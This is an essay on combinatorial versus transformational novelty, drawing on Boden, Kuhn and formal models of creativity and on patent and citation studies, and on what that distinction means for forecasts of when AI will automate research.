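# Combinatorial and transformational novelty in forecasts of automated research

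## What the two kinds of novelty are and why forecasters ask about them

An idea has combinatorial novelty if it joins known ideas, methods or facts in a way that nobody has tried. Transformational novelty means changing the rules or basic concepts of a field, so that people can think of things the old rules didn't allow. The distinction comes from the study of human creativity. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) adopted it because some of them suspect that AI models are good at combining ideas but bad at transforming fields, or unable to do so. If they are right, and if research sometimes needs a transformation, fully automated research may take longer to arrive than AI's quick progress in programming and mathematics suggests.

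### Three kinds of creativity

The vocabulary comes mostly from the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Her *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) defined creativity as the ability to produce ideas that are new and valuable, and distinguished three ways of producing them.

Combination ("combinational" creativity in her spelling, "combinatorial" in much of the later work on AI) is the easiest kind for people. It means linking familiar ideas that had little to do with each other before. William Harvey, for example, made a new link between two familiar things when he described the heart as a pump.

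Exploration takes place within a conceptual space, which is the set of ideas that a field's present concepts, rules and standards allow. Boden's scientific example is a theory of chemical molecules. A chemist who works out a molecule that the theory permits but nobody has described has explored the space without changing it. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden compared this to a driver who leaves the motorway for a road they had never noticed, and who may be surprised to find a village that was already on the map.

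Transformational novelty changes the constraints that determine which ideas are possible. Boden's standard example is benzene. If all organic molecules are basically strings of carbon atoms, then benzene cannot be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that it was one. By changing a single constraint, from open chain to closed, he opened up the whole of aromatic chemistry, which chemists explored for many years.

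The debate about AI usually runs on two categories instead of three, because combination and exploration both leave a field's rules alone. Luke and Cronin, in *Transformation Is All You Need*, divide things in the same place: some search applies known operations to a problem, and some search tries to change the operations. The line is not sharp. Boden herself pointed out that any rule change, however trivial, makes possible something that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether a given change is superficial or fundamental. (Several researchers have since tried to define the difference formally.)

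Transformation is also uncommon. On Boden's account, exploration is the vast majority of what even historically important scientists do, and Crick and Watson spent most of their time on it too. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy reports in *The Types of Creativity* that Boden put exploration at 97 percent of human creativity, which is presumably an impression rather than a count.

Boden also distinguished two senses in which an idea can be new. It is "P-creative" (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, and "H-creative" (H for historical) if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a torn sleeve has had a P-creative idea, even though Shakespeare had it first. Either sense can apply to any of the three kinds of creativity. For example, a historically new idea may simply combine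 familiar ones, and a student may transform their own concepts and arrive at ones already in textbooks.

BACON, a family of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues began developing in the 1970s, shows how the distinctions apply to a machine. The programs found Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law in experimental data that scientists had recorded long before. These laws were new only to the programs. The programs also only explored. Their designers had primed them to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest, whereas Boden thought the real breakthrough of Galileo and the scientists after him was to ask whether nature had any mathematical patterns to find. People had "spoon-fed" the programs the relevant questions. Some forecasters now have a similar worry about language models, the AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text.

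### Normal science and revolutions

Boden was describing how ideas arise in a mind. The idea that a whole field sometimes needs new foundations owes most to Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that most research is "normal science". Researchers in a mature field share a paradigm, meaning an exemplary achievement and the theories, instruments and standards that come with it, and they spend their careers on the puzzles it leaves open. Kuhn called this mopping up, and wrote that it "does not aim at novelties of fact or theory". The search for elements to fill the gaps in the periodic table was normal science, because finding one was cause for congratulation but not surprise. Anomalies are results that persistently fail to fit the paradigm. If they undermine confidence in it, the field enters a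 crisis, and a revolution occurs if an incompatible paradigm then replaces the old one, in whole or in part.

Oxygen is his best-known example. Joseph Priestley had collected the gas by 1775 but took it for ordinary air with less than its usual share of phlogiston, which chemists then used to explain burning. Priestley could not see it as a distinct gas, but Antoine Lavoisier, who already doubted the phlogiston theory, came to do so. Lavoisier's new account of combustion became central to a reformulation of chemistry.

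According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, philosophers were at first hostile to Kuhn's work, largely because he seemed to make the choice between theories irrational. Forecasters need only some of his claims. One they draw on is that new theories come only from anomalies, never from steadily extending a theory that works. Another is that normal science is very effective at exposing anomalies because it works out a paradigm in ever finer detail, so routine work and revolutions are less separate than they look. Kuhn also held that revolutions can be small. The discovery of X-rays unsettled physicists who worked on radiation, but astronomers could simply add X-rays to the list of known things.

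### What forecasters are trying to date

Automated research is research in which AI systems choose, carry out and interpret the work with little or no human direction. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach this or some other stated capability, usually given as a probability distribution over dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) includes a distribution from a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its median is in mid-2032, with a 10% chance of arrival before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2085. These forecasts can change a lot in a year. The AI Futures Project titled its 10 November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own improvement.

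Nobody can measure progress towards automated research directly, so forecasters extrapolate from proxies. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* describes two. One is the computing power that goes into AI, but forecasters have to rely on "vibes" to judge how much of it would match the best human researchers. The other is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this "time horizon" for software tasks, and the *AI 2027* forecasters extended its trend to date the arrival of a "superhuman coder". The definition in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* requires this coder to be able to implement experiments, but deliberately does not require it to think of them or decide which should come first.

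That remaining skill is called research taste, which means being good at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from their results. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* treats it as a separate stage, after the automation of coding. Good taste need not involve any transformation, since a researcher can be excellent at judging which of twenty ordinary experiments will give useful results. The same post lists "true original thinking" among the things that current AI might lack, and leaves the matter to each forecaster's judgement.

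A verifier is an easy and reliable way to check whether a proposed answer is right, such as a program that checks proofs or a test of how fast some code runs. With a verifier, a machine can produce many candidates and keep the ones that pass. The older programs that Boden discussed show the difference this makes. Evolutionary programs, which change their own rules at random and breed from the best results, could evolve a good method for sorting lists because a machine can check whether a list is in order. But when the artist Karl Sims evolved pictures in a similar way, a person had to pick the winners, because Sims did not know which visual qualities the program should select for.

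Transformational ideas are hard for verifiers to judge because they break some of the rules a field currently uses to tell good work from bad, and the field may reject them out of hand. Ignaz Semmelweis met with abuse for claiming that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands. Kuhn thought there is "no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community" for choosing between rival paradigms, and such assent is slow and hard to win.

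### The argument and the ways to reject it

In these terms the forecasting argument is short:

1. AI models produce new ideas mainly by recombining what is known and by searching within existing rules.
2. Some of the steps that a research programme has to take need transformational ideas.
3. So the full automation of that research will come later than trends in coding or problem solving suggest.

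The opening premise is fairly recent. In 2009 Boden thought that combination was the hardest of the three kinds for a computer to do well, because a machine could pair concepts endlessly but lacked the stock of knowledge that lets a person see which pairings are interesting. Language models are trained on so much of what people have written that recombination came to look like their strength. In August 2024 the software writer Jon Udell wrote that most creative acts are new recombinations, which language models greatly help people to make. He thought genuinely novel ideas were very rare and did not expect the models to produce them. In *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) surveyed methods for getting research ideas out of language models and concluded that the methods mostly stay at the combinatorial or exploratory level, with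 transformational creativity "still elusive". However, they assign methods to levels largely by how the methods work, and they describe the assignments as tendencies, not guaranteed outcomes.

The second premise applies Kuhn's argument to the research being forecast. If a problem is an anomaly for the field's present concepts, more work within those concepts will not solve it, just as listing more open carbon chains will never produce a ring. The part of a research programme that cannot proceed without new concepts is its novelty bottleneck. It may still hold up the whole programme even if all the other work goes a hundred times faster.

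The conclusion also depends on the assumption, usually unstated, that the trends don't capture the ability in question. A time horizon for software tasks might rise for years without any of the tasks requiring a new concept. But as the tasks get longer, they might begin to require conceptual work. In that case the trend already includes some of the difficulty, and a forecaster who adds a delay for it counts that part twice.

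The conclusion is about delay, and some people who hold such views make only modest claims about it. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues only that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) is not extremely likely within ten years. This matters to him because he thinks people who work on the dangers of AI put too much of their effort into plans that help only if it arrives within that time.

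One can resist the argument in three places. One way is to deny the opening premise and hold that models transform as well as recombine. Boden argued this about computers in general. She replied to the old complaint that a computer does only what its program tells it to do by saying that a program may contain rules for changing its own rules. In her most striking example, researchers at the University of Sussex were using an evolutionary program to design oscillators in real hardware and were amazed to find that they had a primitive radio receiver, which was picking up signals from a nearby computer monitor. Critics had said that a new sense organ of this kind could arise only in biology. Boden granted that the result was an accident and that nobody could confidently set out to repeat it. The example also predates language models, so anyone who argues that they transform needs other examples.

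One can also deny that transformation is a separate kind of novelty. On this view, it is recombination and search at a larger scale, or one level up, and a system that does enough of them will eventually transform its field. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins described transformation as exploration of the space of possible rules. Luke and Cronin likewise treat it as a search among ways of organising a problem, and they think it happens constantly in ordinary life, for example when a golf teacher tells a beginner to hold the club as if it were a bird. In their account, Kekulé could always have thought of the ring, but it was so unusual that he was unlikely to see it. They expect this higher-level search to be much slower than the ordinary kind and to have a different measure of success. Boden replied to Wiggins that the distinction survives because exploration leaves all the starting rules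 as they were, while transformation changes some of them. But she also noted that biological evolution has produced enormous changes in bodily form through many small steps, few if any of which would count as a transformation.

The last reply accepts that models only recombine but denies that the research in question needs more than that. If nearly all of science is exploration, a particular research programme might not need the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came close to this position in the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update*. He named two abilities that current systems may well lack, learning continually on the job and learning from few examples, but still found it plausible that hugely scaled-up versions of those systems could automate all or almost all AI research and development. He was not writing about transformational ideas, but the same reasoning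 applies to them, since a limitation delays automation only if the work requires the missing ability. Whether it does may vary by field. A forecaster could think that recombination is enough for capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able or cheaper to train and run, but not for alignment research, which tries to make those systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

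## Deciding which kind of novelty a result shows

The forecasting argument and the replies to it all assume that people can tell a transformation from a combination. Boden offered a test in a passage that *Creativity identified with transformation* reproduces. She called an idea "merely novel" if the rules behind familiar ideas could also describe or produce it, and genuinely original if they could not. To apply this test, a judge has to know what the rules were, and in most fields nobody has written them down. Boden also allowed for degrees, and wrote in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010) that a thinker may push the limits of a style only slightly.

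Later researchers tried to make the test precise. Their definitions don't settle hard cases, but they show what two judges would have to agree on before classifying a result.

### Rules, search and evaluation

Boden's account ran together the rules that say what belongs in a conceptual space and the methods people use to move around in it. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, pulled them apart. His formalism has four main parts:

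- The universe, U, contains every possible idea, including those that nobody in the field would accept at present.
- The rules, R, pick out the ideas that count as proper members of the field. These ideas form the conceptual space, C, which lies inside U.
- The search method, T, is the way a particular person or machine gets from ideas already in hand to new ones.
- The evaluation, E, rates how good an idea is.

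In the benzene case, U contains rings and chains of carbon alike. R admitted only chains before Kekulé, so the ring lay in U but outside C. E was whether a proposed structure explained the chemical data, and shape didn't come into it. Wiggins pointed out that E stayed the same when R changed, so chemists could use a standard they already had to see that the new rules were better. Transformations of this sort are easier to check than the ones Kuhn worried about, in which the standards change too. (Wiggins left it to future work to explain how a discovery can change E.)

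Given both R and T, a good idea can be out of reach for two reasons. It may lie outside C, and then the rules must change, or it may lie inside C where the present search method never gets to it, and then a better technique is enough. Wiggins compared an expert organist, who can harmonise a hymn tune in Bach's style at sight, with a student who struggles to do it at all. Both follow the same rules, but the organist has a better T. Wiggins called a change of rules "R-transformational" and a change of technique "T-transformational", and he thought only a change of rules matched what Boden meant.

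Two terms from Wiggins help clarify the idea of a novelty bottleneck. "Conceptual uninspiration" means that a space contains no valued ideas, and "generative uninspiration" means that the search method fails to find the valued ideas in the space. Faster search fixes only generative uninspiration. Researchers in a stuck field can't easily tell which problem they have, because they observe only that they have searched and found nothing. When an AI system solves a problem that people thought would need new concepts, one possible explanation is that the solution was already in the conceptual space C and the system had a better search method T.

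Wiggins also showed that a transformation need not be important. A rule change may admit only one new idea, which could be dull. Someone may also find an idea within the existing conceptual space, C, that is so well hidden that finding it matters more than most rule changes. He thought an outside observer would often be unable to tell these events apart, and concluded that Boden's boundary between exploration and transformation was ill-defined as it stood.

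Wiggins's repair was to treat rules as things one can search through. If we write R and T as strings of symbols in some language, the set of all such strings is itself a universe. A person who changes the rules moves from one string to another, using one method to search rule sets and another to evaluate them. Transformation is therefore exploration one level up. Wiggins suggested a minimal standard for evaluating new rules. They are worth having if they let the search reach at least one new idea that is valuable under the old E, as the new rules in the benzene example easily do.

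If this is right, transformation needs no faculty that a machine must lack. But the formalism doesn't account for how much searching this takes. Judging a rule set requires searching the space it defines, so every step at the higher level may take a whole search at the lower one. Wiggins also thought the creator had to be aware, in some sense, of the rules it was changing, a condition that many uses of his result leave out. He classed happy accidents separately as "serendipitous" creativity, which would presumably include the accidental radio receiver from Sussex.

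In *A closer look at creativity as search* (2012), Graeme Ritchie, a computer scientist at Aberdeen, identified a gap in the higher level. It sorts possible systems into acceptable, valued and reachable ones but doesn't specify which one is the new system, so Wiggins had not defined what makes one space a transformation of another. In Ritchie's replacement, a system consists of a rating from 0 to 1 of how well each idea fits the field's norms, a rating of how valuable it is, and a search method. A new system is a transformation of an old one if the higher-level search can reach the new one from the old one and the two differ in their ratings of fit.

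Ritchie noted that a difference over a single idea would satisfy this definition, and that people who think of transformation as radical might want to strengthen it. Because the ratings are numbers, even a small change in one of them counts. If the field's rating of one molecule rose from 0.6 to 0.7, that would be a transformation, even though a cut-off at 0.5 would have admitted the molecule both before and after. A forecaster using a definition this permissive therefore also needs some measure of how big the change was.

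### Counting what depends on a rule

Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025) proposed a measure of transformative potential in *Transformational Creativity in Science*. They represent a conceptual space as a graph of nodes connected by arrows, where each node is a constraint on what the field accepts. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first depends on the second, meaning that nobody can use the first without assuming the second. The arrows never form a loop. Nodes that depend on nothing are axioms, and all others are rules. A node's transformative potential is the number of nodes that depend on it, directly or through others.

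A small field might have one axiom, A, and four rules. R1 and R2 depend on A, R3 depends on R1, and R4 depends on both R1 and R2.

| Node | Nodes that depend on it | Transformative potential |
|---|---|---|
| A | R1, R2, R3, R4 | 4 |
| R1 | R3, R4 | 2 |
| R2 | R4 | 1 |
| R3 | none | 0 |
| R4 | none | 0 |

R4 counts only once towards A's score, even though two routes lead from it to A.

Schapiro and colleagues prove that in any such graph with at least one rule, the node with the highest score is an axiom. The proof starts with the rule that has the most dependents, which here is R1. Because R1 is a rule, it depends on some other node. Everything that depends on R1 also depends on that other node, and so does R1 itself, so the other node has at least one more dependent than R1. No rule has more dependents than R1, so the other node must be an axiom.

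The printed definitions contain two errors. First, they use the same formula for a node's prerequisites and its dependents, collecting every node from which a path leads to that node. Arrows point from a constraint to whatever it depends on, so this formula gives the dependents. The prerequisites are the nodes that paths from that node lead to. A reader who mixed up the two would put R4 at the top with a score of 3 and A at the bottom with 0, which is the opposite of the theorem. Second, the paper draws an arrow whenever one constraint is a subset of another. Every set is a subset of itself, so read literally, this makes every node depend on itself and leaves no axioms. Changing "subset" to "strict subset" fixes this, and the proof holds.

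The theorem shows less than its title, "Modifying Axioms has the Most Transformative Potential", might suggest. A rule can still score higher than an axiom. If the small field had a second axiom on which nothing depended, that axiom would score 0 and R1 would still score 2. The result also follows from the paper's definitions of axioms and scores, without any evidence from the history of science (the historical cases are illustrations). And the score depends only on which node is changed, not on what the change is. Replacing A with nonsense has a potential of 4, the same as replacing it with a deep truth.

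A high score doesn't mean that the dependent rules change much, either. In relativity, one of the paper's examples, new axioms changed the formula for momentum from mv to mv/√(1 − v²/c²), but the two formulas give almost the same value for anything moving much slower than light.

The theorem covers only changes to existing nodes, which is the more serious gap for judging AI. Schapiro and colleagues leave adding and removing nodes and arrows to future work. A new concept therefore has no score, and simply extending the count to cover it would give it a score of zero on the day someone proposed it, because nothing would depend on it yet. The researchers also think their theory may suit formal subjects such as mathematics and computer science best.

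### The verdict depends on who draws the space

Suppose a second judge of the same small field splits R3 into ten separate results. R1's score rises from 2 to 11 and A's from 4 to 13, though the field hasn't changed. Even in mathematics, the choice of axioms is partly a matter of taste. Given Euclid's other assumptions, his parallel postulate (through a point not on a line there is exactly one parallel to it) is equivalent to the theorem that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees. A textbook can start from either and derive the other, and whichever it starts from will look fundamental.

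Benzene is hard to classify for the same reason. If the rule was that carbon atoms form chains, Kekulé's ring broke it. But if the rule was that each carbon atom forms four bonds, as Kekulé himself had argued some years earlier, the ring was already allowed and his proposal was exploratory. Chemists of the time held both ideas, and the formalisms give no way to choose which one counts as the rule.

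One partial remedy is to write down the space beforehand. *Universe of Thoughts* (Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani, 2025) does this for problems given to language models. It divides the conditions on a solution into requirements that must not change and assumptions that may, and counts only a change of assumptions as transformational. In one task, the model must design a traffic policy for a one-lane bridge under fixed crossing constraints, so an answer that ignored those constraints would be wrong rather than transformational. Two judges who agree on such a list may still disagree about a result, but they will be judging it against the same requirements and assumptions.

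### Whether everything is recombination

Another objection is that transformations are themselves combinations. Arthur Koestler argued in *The Act of Creation* (1964) that creative acts join two frames of thought that people normally keep apart. The philosopher Paul Thagard examined a hundred scientific discoveries and a hundred inventions and concluded that combining mental representations could account for them. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton models scientific creativity as a partly random process of combination. The economist W. Brian Arthur wrote in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that new technologies combine existing ones and then become parts of later ones.

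Mathematics gives this view some of its best support. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) grants that every new definition is at some level "built from existing primitives". Galois's groups, for instance, came out of permutations of the roots of an equation, which Lagrange had studied decades earlier. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami showed how to model non-Euclidean geometry inside Euclid's by giving words such as "line" and "distance" different meanings. The old rules can therefore describe the new geometry, so one of the standard examples of a transformation fails Boden's test on a strict reading.

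The objection is right that new results are made of old parts, but that is not a strong reason to drop the distinction, because a combination may still do something that none of its parts did. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* separates a new instance of a known kind of object from a new kind of object that lets people redescribe a whole subject. Group theory was a new kind, and no number of solved equations would have amounted to it. But the paper leaves open what makes an object genuinely new rather than "a fresh assembly of existing pieces", and two judges would need help with that question. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) looks at what happens after a result appears, and its central claim is that open-ended intelligence changes the space in which later search takes place. On that view, a combination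 becomes transformational when people start to use it as a building block or as a standard for judging other ideas.

The objection also weakens the case for pessimism about AI. If Kekulé and Galois were recombining, then "AI models only recombine" does not by itself identify a limitation. A pessimist would have to say which combinations the models miss, perhaps the ones between very distant ideas or the ones whose value no existing standard shows. That claim is better because evidence could bear on it. It also replaces a difference in kind with a difference in how often AI models find such combinations, and forecasters can include that rate in a forecasting model.

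### The product and the process

Judges may also disagree because one looks at the result and the other at the method used to reach it. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (Duede, 2025) illustrates this with the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss saw that they form fifty pairs, each adding up to 101. A computer can add them one by one. Both get 5,050, but most philosophers would call only Gauss's method creative.

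Duede's main example is a record set by FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, on the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. The largest previously known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points. In FunSearch, a language model wrote short programs for choosing points, a checker scored the resulting sets, and the best programs went back to the model as examples. After about a million rounds, FunSearch had found a set of 512 points. Only the checker contained anything specific to the problem. Duede thinks the approach was probably creative in a general or engineering sense but was not *mathematical* creativity, because it made no central use of mathematicians' expertise. Someone judging only the product doesn't need to settle whether the process was creative. The result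 is exploratory because it is a larger example of a known kind of object.

The computer scientists Franceschelli and Musolesi make a similar distinction in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026), which covers language models that run in a loop, use tools and act on the results. They distinguish "functionalist" creativity, which is judged from outputs, from "ontological" creativity, which concerns the process and the creator. A piece of work can show one without the other, as when a chef invents a new way to cut carrots for a stew that turns out the same as ever. They find that agents have functionalist creativity of the combinational and exploratory kinds. On the ontological side, they think agents lack intentions, motivation of their own, and learning that carries over from one task to the next.

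They also deny that agents reach transformational creativity. They argue that a language model predicts likely continuations of human text, so whatever it produces, including a new tool for its own use, stays within what that text already contains. This is the weakest part of the paper. They say the output alone is enough to identify which form of creativity it shows, yet they rule out transformational creativity because of how the output is produced. A model of human text also gives some probability to sentences that break a field's rules, so the question is how often it produces a good one and whether anything picks it out. They allow that further training could push a model away from the human pattern. They wrote in April 2026, before that autumn's results in mathematics, but their argument about how models work would apply to those results just as well, so one clear case of a new concept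 from a language model would count heavily against it.

Philosophers disagree about whether to credit AI systems with creativity or discovery. Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that production by rules can be creative only in a way that requires agency, and that the rules of generative AI model some functions of agency without creating any. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, take the opposite view of discovery. They conclude that discovery consists in exposing or bridging a gap in knowledge, and that an AI system can do either without the understanding that human discoverers usually have. Jocelyn Bell Burnell, for example, was a second-year doctoral student when she noticed odd "scruff" in the output of a radio telescope. She could not explain it, but everyone agrees that she discovered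 the pulsar.

A forecaster can estimate a timeline without deciding who deserves credit for a result. If a machine supplies a concept that a research programme lacked, the programme advances whether or not the machine intended it to. Knowing how the machine produced the result still helps the forecaster guess whether the success will happen again, because a lucky accident and a repeatable method may produce identical results once.

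### Four graded questions

No standard test is available. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which gave AI systems problems that people had solved but not yet published, says it has no concrete proposals for experiments to measure whether AI can produce useful definitions and frameworks. Franceschelli and Musolesi suspect that the problem of testing for transformation may be unsolvable, since designing the test would itself take transformational work.

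Judges can still grade results after the fact, and grades carry more information than a yes or no. Before they start, they should fix the field and the date, and list the assumptions that researchers in the field shared at that date. Then each judge separately answers four questions:

1. **How far apart were the parts it joined?** Two methods from the same subfield are close. Ideas from fields whose researchers don't read each other are distant, and citation records can supply a rough measure.
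2. **What new concepts did it introduce?** A concept is new if the old vocabulary has no short phrase for it and later statements need it. A new name for a familiar procedure doesn't count, and neither does a record-breaking example of a known object.
3. **Which old assumptions did it drop?** The judges take these from the list and note how much else on the list rested on them. This is the useful part of the graph model, and it works without exact counts.
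4. **How much later work depends on it?** The test is how much others would have to rewrite if the result disappeared. A paper that merely mentions it doesn't depend on it.

Non-Euclidean geometry is a good test case because almost everyone calls it transformational. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani's work can serve as the incremental case. They turned Boden's three kinds of creativity into three procedures for prompting a language model. One borrows a mechanism from a distant field, another varies an existing answer, and the third changes the assumptions of the problem. Their test tasks included 100 that asked for scientific hypotheses. With a small open model, the best of the three procedures won 32.7% of its pairwise comparisons, against 25.5% for the next-best method.

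| Question | Non-Euclidean geometry | *Universe of Thoughts* |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the parts | Short: almost all the material was Euclid's | Moderate: a theory of human creativity and methods of prompting, which others had begun to connect |
| New concepts | Several, including a plane in which a line has many parallels through one point | Few: the authors claim no new basic operations |
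| Assumptions dropped | The parallel postulate, and the belief that only one geometry is possible | None that the field shared |
| Later work that depends on it | A great deal, after a long delay | Too early to tell |

Non-Euclidean geometry gets a low grade on distance, so a forecaster who measured only how unusual a combination was would have overlooked it. Its grade on assumptions also needs care, because Schapiro and colleagues present it as a change to one axiom, allowing either no parallels to a line through a point outside it or at least two. Allowing two or more requires only that change. But Euclid's other assumptions already imply that at least one parallel exists, so a geometry with none must give up another assumption too.

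The unwritten assumption that Euclid's geometry was the only one probably mattered more than the formal axioms. In 1733 the Italian priest Girolamo Saccheri denied the parallel postulate, hoping to find a contradiction, and correctly derived many theorems of non-Euclidean geometry. He rejected them as absurd because he shared that assumption. Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai, who published around 1830, derived some of the same theorems and accepted them. A judge who listed only the formal axioms would have trouble saying what Lobachevsky and Bolyai did that Saccheri had not.

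The prompting paper is incremental on every question we can answer so far, even though it is about transformation. The exploratory procedure, which does not change the problem's assumptions, performed best in the comparison.

Separate grades also make broad claims about AI easier to interpret precisely. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that AI's impressive achievements in mathematics do not establish that it can invent new concepts and theories. This claim concerns the second question, and it could be true even of a proof that joined very distant fields or became the basis for a lot of later work.

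The fourth question is hard to use in a forecast made now, because a result's effect on later work can take decades to appear. Few mathematicians took much notice of Lobachevsky and Bolyai for more than thirty years, so judges in 1840 would have given the new geometry a very low score on later work. Judges of an AI result from last month would have to leave the fourth question blank and rely on the other three.

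## Measuring recombination and disruption in the scientific record

We can see what later researchers did with older results, which we can't yet do for last month's. If someone could count how often, in two centuries of science and invention, progress required a new concept, forecasters would have a base rate to start from before considering anything special about AI. If most advances only recombined existing concepts, a machine that only recombines could do most of what human researchers have done. The count wouldn't show whether those advances depended on the few that required new concepts.

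To estimate the rate, researchers must choose what to count, such as papers or patents, and find a feature of the record that distinguishes recombinations from everything else. Nobody has graded millions of papers by hand, so they rely on patent codes, reference lists and citations.

### New combinations and new components in patents

Patents allow the most direct count of recombinations, because examiners at the US Patent Office label each patent with codes for the technologies that make the invention new. There are about 161,000 codes, such as 505/160, which covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring and testing. The Office can create a new code if the existing ones don't cover what is new. A patent that combines existing codes for the first time therefore indicates a recombination, while a new code suggests a new component.

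*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) applied this idea to patents from 1790 to 2010. Suppose two patents have the codes {A} and {A, B}, and three more follow with {A, B}, {C, D, E} and {E}, in that order. The new patent with {A, B} reuses an old combination. The one with {C, D, E} introduces three new codes and a new combination. The patent with {E} uses an old code, but no earlier patent used that code alone, so {E} also counts as a new combination. The five patents contain five codes and four distinct combinations.

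In the real data, 77% of patents had at least two codes. About 60% introduced a new combination and 40% reused an old one, and this ratio hardly changed over two centuries. But new codes accumulated as fast as patents only until about 1870, when their growth slowed sharply.

These figures allow a rough base rate. By 2010 the Office had granted nearly eight million patents for inventions. There are 161,000 codes, so at most about 2% of those patents can have introduced one. Youn and colleagues also date about 150,000 of the codes to the late nineteenth century or earlier. That leaves about 11,000 for the seven million or so patents granted since, or roughly 0.15%. Van der Leeuw, Lobo and Strumsky, two of whom also worked on the study by Youn and colleagues, used the codes to sort patents by the newness of their components and likewise found "a very limited role" for original technologies.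 But they also found that reuse had recently overtaken recombination as the source of most new patents. The two studies disagree on this point, presumably because they drew the line between reuse and recombination differently.

There are good reasons to distrust the lower figure. When the Office creates a code, it also adds that code to every earlier patent that fits. The method therefore dates a technology to the oldest patent that contains it, even though the conceptual step may have been recognising it as a distinct technology. And 11,000 codes seems very few for a century that produced electronics, computing and genetic engineering. But the count may also be too high, because many codes mark small technical differences rather than new concepts.

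The distance between codes doesn't identify breakthroughs either. The patent on recombinant DNA, which Youn and colleagues describe as undeniably a breakthrough, has 24 codes, 20 of them from the same class, so by their measure most of the codes it combined were close together.

A larger problem is that this base rate counts every patent equally. If 2% of patents introduce new components and the other 98% recombine them, every patent in the 98% depends on the 2%. To estimate the share of progress that came from recombination, a forecaster would need to know how much would have been lost without each new component, which code counts don't measure.

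### Rare combinations in papers

Science has no equivalent of the patent codes, so researchers look at what papers cite. Uzzi et al. (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, studied 17.9 million papers. For every pair of works in a paper's reference list, they noted which two journals the works came from. They then counted how often each pair of journals occurred in that year's papers, and compared this with how often it occurred when the citations were shuffled at random, keeping the number of citations to and from each paper the same. A pair's z-score is its real count minus its average shuffled count, divided by the standard deviation of the shuffled counts. In 1980, scientists cited the journals *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia* together far more often than chance would predict (a z-score of 21.55), and *Tetrahedron* and *Life Sciences* far less often (−17.67).

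Uzzi et al. summarised each paper's many pairs with two numbers. The median shows how conventional the paper is overall, and the 10th percentile shows whether it includes some unusual pairs. Most papers were extremely conventional. In the 1990s, only 2.67% had a median below zero, though about 41% had a 10th percentile below zero.

They then asked which papers became "hits", meaning the 5% with the most citations eight years after publication. The percentages of papers that did so were:

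| | Some unusual pairs | No unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Median in the more conventional half | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Median in the less conventional half | 5.33% | 2.05% |

Papers that added something unusual to a very conventional base had the best citation prospects. If citations are a fair measure of value, this supports high expectations of recombination.

Uzzi et al. use Newton as an example of how scientists sometimes deliberately make new ideas look conventional. He presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry, even though his new calculus was important to his insights. The example also shows a weakness in their method, since a paper with a new central idea may have entirely ordinary references. Non-Euclidean geometry would probably have scored as conventional too.

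Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, tried to measure surprise more directly by building a model that predicts the next year's research. They described each paper by its keywords ("contents") and the journals it cites ("contexts"). The model places keywords close together if earlier papers used them in similar combinations, and does the same separately for journals. It assigns higher probability to future combinations of items that are close together and popular. Papers with less probable combinations count as more surprising.

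The model was run on almost 20 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. It could tell a real combination of keywords from a random one at least 95% of the time. This supports the view that researchers mostly stay close to what they and others have done. But most random combinations make no sense and are easy to reject, so the result doesn't mean that 95% of research was predictable.

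Among the biomedical papers, those with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely as a random paper to be among the top 10% by citations. Those with the most surprising journals were four times as likely, and those with both were about five times as likely. Shi and Evans also measured how much of an outsider each team was, using the distance between its usual publishing venues and the venue of the paper. The teams with the greatest distance were 3.5 times as likely to write a hit. This distance predicted hits better than the variety of backgrounds within a team or within one person's career.

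The data include only outsiders who got their work published, so we don't know how many failed. I'm therefore cautious about inferring that language models, which are trained on the literature of every field, should be excellent outsiders, or at least about relying on the number. If most outsiders failed, a model that imitates them would produce many bad papers, which someone would have to separate from the good ones.

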